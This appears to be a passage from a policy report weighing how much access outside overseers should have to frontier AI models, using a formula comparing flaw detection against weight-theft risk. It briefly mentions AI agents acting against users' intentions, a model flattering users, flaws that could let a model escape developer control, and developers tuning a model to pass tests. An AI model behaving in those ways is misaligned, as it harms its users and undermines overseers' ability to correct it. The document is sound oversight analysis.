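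No AI regulator quite fits this description yet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded testing body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026) reports that the body would have a majority-independent board and government oversight, and that developers would at first take part voluntarily. From 2028, Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits, according to MINT Research. But a developer that commissions its own auditor can influence what the auditor sees, unless someone else sets the terms.

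Gomez and colleagues find that internal auditors expose less information to outsiders but may be less independent. They favour having an internal chief auditor who brings in external specialists. A joint laboratory's safety authority could make a similar compromise by giving a few permanent staff broad access and visiting experts only the access each test requires.

### When more access is worth the risk

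The value of giving overseers more access depends on five quantities:

- f, the chance that the model has a serious flaw that the developer missed
- Δd, the added chance that overseers find the flaw and somebody acts on it
- H, the harm averted by doing so
- Δr, the added chance that the weights are stolen
- L, the harm that the theft would cause

Wider access is worth it if

f × Δd × H > Δr × L

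Suppose f is 5%, and having a copy of the weights raises the chance of finding and fixing the flaw by 20 percentage points and the risk of theft by 0.8 points. Suppose hosted access raises them by 18 points and 0.08 points. These values are illustrative, although the theft figures are similar to those worked out earlier for ten overseers with access all year and for 20 days, respectively.

Possession is worthwhile compared with no access if 0.05 × 0.20 × H is greater than 0.008 × L, or L is below 1.25H. Hosted access is worthwhile if L is below 11.25H. Both therefore seem worthwhile if a theft would do as much harm as the flaw. But a laboratory that compared each option only with no access could make a serious mistake, as the next table shows with H and L set at 100 units each.

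| Access | Expected benefit | Expected cost of theft | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Possession | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Possession is better than nothing but only a quarter as good as hosted access. Most of its apparent benefit is something that hosted access would have provided anyway. The useful comparison is between possession and the next-best option, so the laboratory should count only the extra two points of detection and the extra 0.72 points of risk:

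0.05 × 0.02 × H > 0.0072 × L

Handing over a copy is worthwhile only if the harm from the flaw (H) would be at least about seven times the harm from a theft (L).

If hosted access stays at 18 points, the limit is sensitive to how much more an overseer can learn from a copy of the weights.

| Added chance with possession | The step from hosted access pays if L is below |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.14H |
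| 25 points | 0.49H |
| 30 points | 0.83H |
| 32.4 points | 1.00H |
| 40 points | 1.53H |

When the two harms are equal, a copy would break even only if it made overseers nearly twice as effective as hosted access does. A copy that adds 20 points would also break even if hosted access added only 5.6, which might happen if the developer watched the tests and adjusted the model to pass them. A laboratory that wants to keep copies off overseers' computers therefore has a strong reason to make its hosted access good.

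A higher f also changes the answer. With the original detection figures and equal harms, the step to possession breaks even when f reaches 36%. Few routine reviews would start with such a high chance of a serious missed flaw, but a review after a major incident might. This is why triggers reserve the riskier rights for cases where such a flaw is most likely. Even then, a reading room might offer nearly all of the extra detection at much less risk.

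The 0.8 points may understate the risk of possession. The earlier estimate for a copy on an evaluator's own server was a 5% yearly chance of theft. With that figure, the step is worth taking only if L is below about 0.02H.

The formula also works for smaller steps. Many developers already let evaluators query their models, so they must decide whether to add access to internals. Suppose this adds only one point of detection, consistent with the modest results for white-box tools described earlier, and 0.04 points of risk. Adding it would be worthwhile if L were below 1.25H, which makes it a much better option than providing a copy of the weights.

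The decision also depends on whose harm is counted. A developer would bear much of L, because a thief takes its most valuable asset, but the public would bear much of H. If the developer counted all of L and only a fifth of H, it would reject hosted access whenever L was above 2.25H, although the limit for society as a whole is 11.25H. This is another reason not to leave the decision to the developer, even if the developer is honest.

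Nobody has measured any of the five inputs for a frontier model. A METR report published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, which shows that misbehaviour is fairly common. The report doesn't measure how often developers miss a serious flaw, so f remains a guess. Overseers have had too little access to closed weights to build a useful record for estimating Δr.

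Experiments with planted faults help estimate only the detection part of Δd. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it or delays the release. If access raised the chance of detection by 36 percentage points and the developer acted on half of the findings, Δd would be 18 points. If it acted on three-quarters, Δd would rise to 27 points with no further access. Britain's Huawei inspectors found serious defects for years while the company's general software quality barely improved, so a laboratory may gain more from giving overseers the power to delay a release than from giving them deeper access.

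H and L are the hardest to estimate. H might be many times L if the flaw could lead a model to escape its developer's control, but it is probably tiny compared with L if the flaw makes the model flatter its users. The two may often rise together, since a model capable of great harm is also more worth stealing. The formula uses only their ratio, which may be easier to judge than either alone.

### Better security and long access lists

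Overseers might reduce theft by exposing poor security. If a review cuts the laboratory's existing risk R by a fraction k, the formula should use Δr − kR in place of Δr. If hosted access adds 0.08 percentage points of risk, a laboratory whose existing risk is 1% would offset the increase if overseers cut that existing risk by 8%. A laboratory at 18% would need to cut its existing risk by less than half a percent of its value. The vulnerabilities METR found at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest such gains are possible.

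Reviewers can find weak permissions or missing logs without reading a model's activations or holding its weights. Gomez and colleagues observe that audits of access controls and monitoring can draw on ordinary computer security skills. A laboratory could let one team inspect its defences and a different team inspect the model. The security gain from finding such faults would then support oversight, but would do little to justify giving overseers access to the weights. Developers also find some of these faults themselves. Anthropic reported that it had identified errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview, so overseers should get credit only for improvements the developer would not have made without them.

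Outside parties can also make security worse, as happened when a partner built misconfigured tests for Anthropic. A team that reviews a laboratory's defences also ends up with a list of the laboratory's weaknesses.

The other objection is that a laboratory with many insiders gains little by keeping a few overseers out. In the earlier example, ten overseers added 0.37 points to the yearly risk at a laboratory with 1,000 insiders. Using that figure to compare possession with no access raises the limit on L from 1.25H to 2.7H, so the objection is right about the direction of the effect.

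The added risk is that small, however, only because so many other people could already leak the weights. The laboratory should therefore set overseers' terms of access to suit the level of security it is aiming for, rather than the level it has now. A separate copy of the weights on a server with a 5% yearly risk of a leak would add 1.8 percentage points to the total yearly risk, even at the laboratory with 1,000 insiders.

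A developer that excludes overseers on security grounds should apply the same test to its own staff by asking what each researcher can do with direct access to the weights that they couldn't do with hosted access.
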